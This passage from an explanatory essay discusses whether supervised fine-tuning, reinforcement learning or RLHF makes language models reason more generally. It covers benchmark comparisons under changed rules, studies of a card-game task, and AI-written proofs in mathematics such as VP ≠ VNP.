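|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.2% | 43.5% |

But even with real facts, the base model answered only 11 of the 214 questions correctly, all of them simple lookups. The prompt gave instructions and no worked examples, which is a poor way to test a base model, so the result mostly shows that tuning helped Llama respond to instructions. The tuned version still lost more than a third of its accuracy when the facts changed.

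These are the closest comparisons, but they do not isolate the effect of RLHF. Mistral's v0.1 assistant, for example, had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. A better experiment would test a base model and an RLHF-trained version of it on the same altered rules. The prompts would include worked examples that show how to apply a new rule but leave the test rule for the models to work out.

### Training that repairs some failures

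There is better evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can help a model cope with changed rules. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares it with supervised fine-tuning on a card game in which the model must make 24 from four cards. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, face cards were all worth 10 during training, but in the test a jack was worth 11, a queen 12 and a king 13. Given a jack, 8, 4 and 2, a model could add the cards under the first rule but would need something like 8 × (11 − 4 × 2) under the second.

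*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, across four versions of the tasks, reinforcement learning improved performance under changed rules by 3% to 61%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 8% to 80%. Since supervised fine-tuning is next-token prediction, this somewhat supports the view that prediction teaches narrower skills. But the reinforcement learning started from a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, which the model needed to produce answers in a stable format.

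Later work suggests that the difference depends partly on the fine-tuning data and on whether the model follows the changed instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) measures how well models follow the new instructions separately from whether they can do the task. Most of the fine-tuned models followed the new instructions poorly, so their low scores do not necessarily mean they lacked the skill. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that supervised fine-tuning also generalises to new problems when its examples cover the necessary methods well enough.

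Training on a single game or task also differs greatly from pretraining on a large part of the web. A model trained only on games in which a jack is worth 10 is unlikely to learn that the value could change. Ordinary text describes many card games with different rules.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce a general method either. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that models trained with verifiable rewards on questions about how changing a program would affect its behavior also improved on similar mathematics problems in ordinary language. But *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes an instruction-tuned model that mastered an inversion task through reinforcement learning without learning a strategy that worked reliably outside that task. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives examples of fine-tuned models failing after a change to a problem's central rule. These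 experiments support the idea that some kinds of training can make reasoning more general, but they do not show that RLHF does, because none of them used human preferences as the reward.

### Open problems in mathematics

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes them. The problem concerns the permanent of a square matrix, a sum with the same terms as the determinant but without the minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows polynomially with the size of the matrix. The proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

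Other results from 2026 are also far from school exercises. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

These systems cannot have recalled a proof of VP ≠ VNP from their training data, because nobody had found one. They had to combine known ideas in a new way, which is a very difficult version of the third test of generality. Han and colleagues worried that pretraining might leave a model with narrow reasoning that later reinforcement learning could not overcome. These systems were built on text prediction, so their mathematical results are strong evidence against the most pessimistic version of that view.

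They are much weaker evidence about what pretraining alone achieves, because the systems also had extensive reinforcement learning. If some of the reasoning came from post-training, it more likely came from training with verifiable rewards than from RLHF, because a program can check a proof.

A model that solves a famous problem may still be unreliable on easy ones. A system can make thousands of attempts at a proof and keep the one that passes a checker, whereas Kelly and colleagues counted every mistake. Researchers could test how much of the mathematical ability came from pretraining by giving the base versions of these models the same problems, with worked proofs in the prompt and the same number of attempts.
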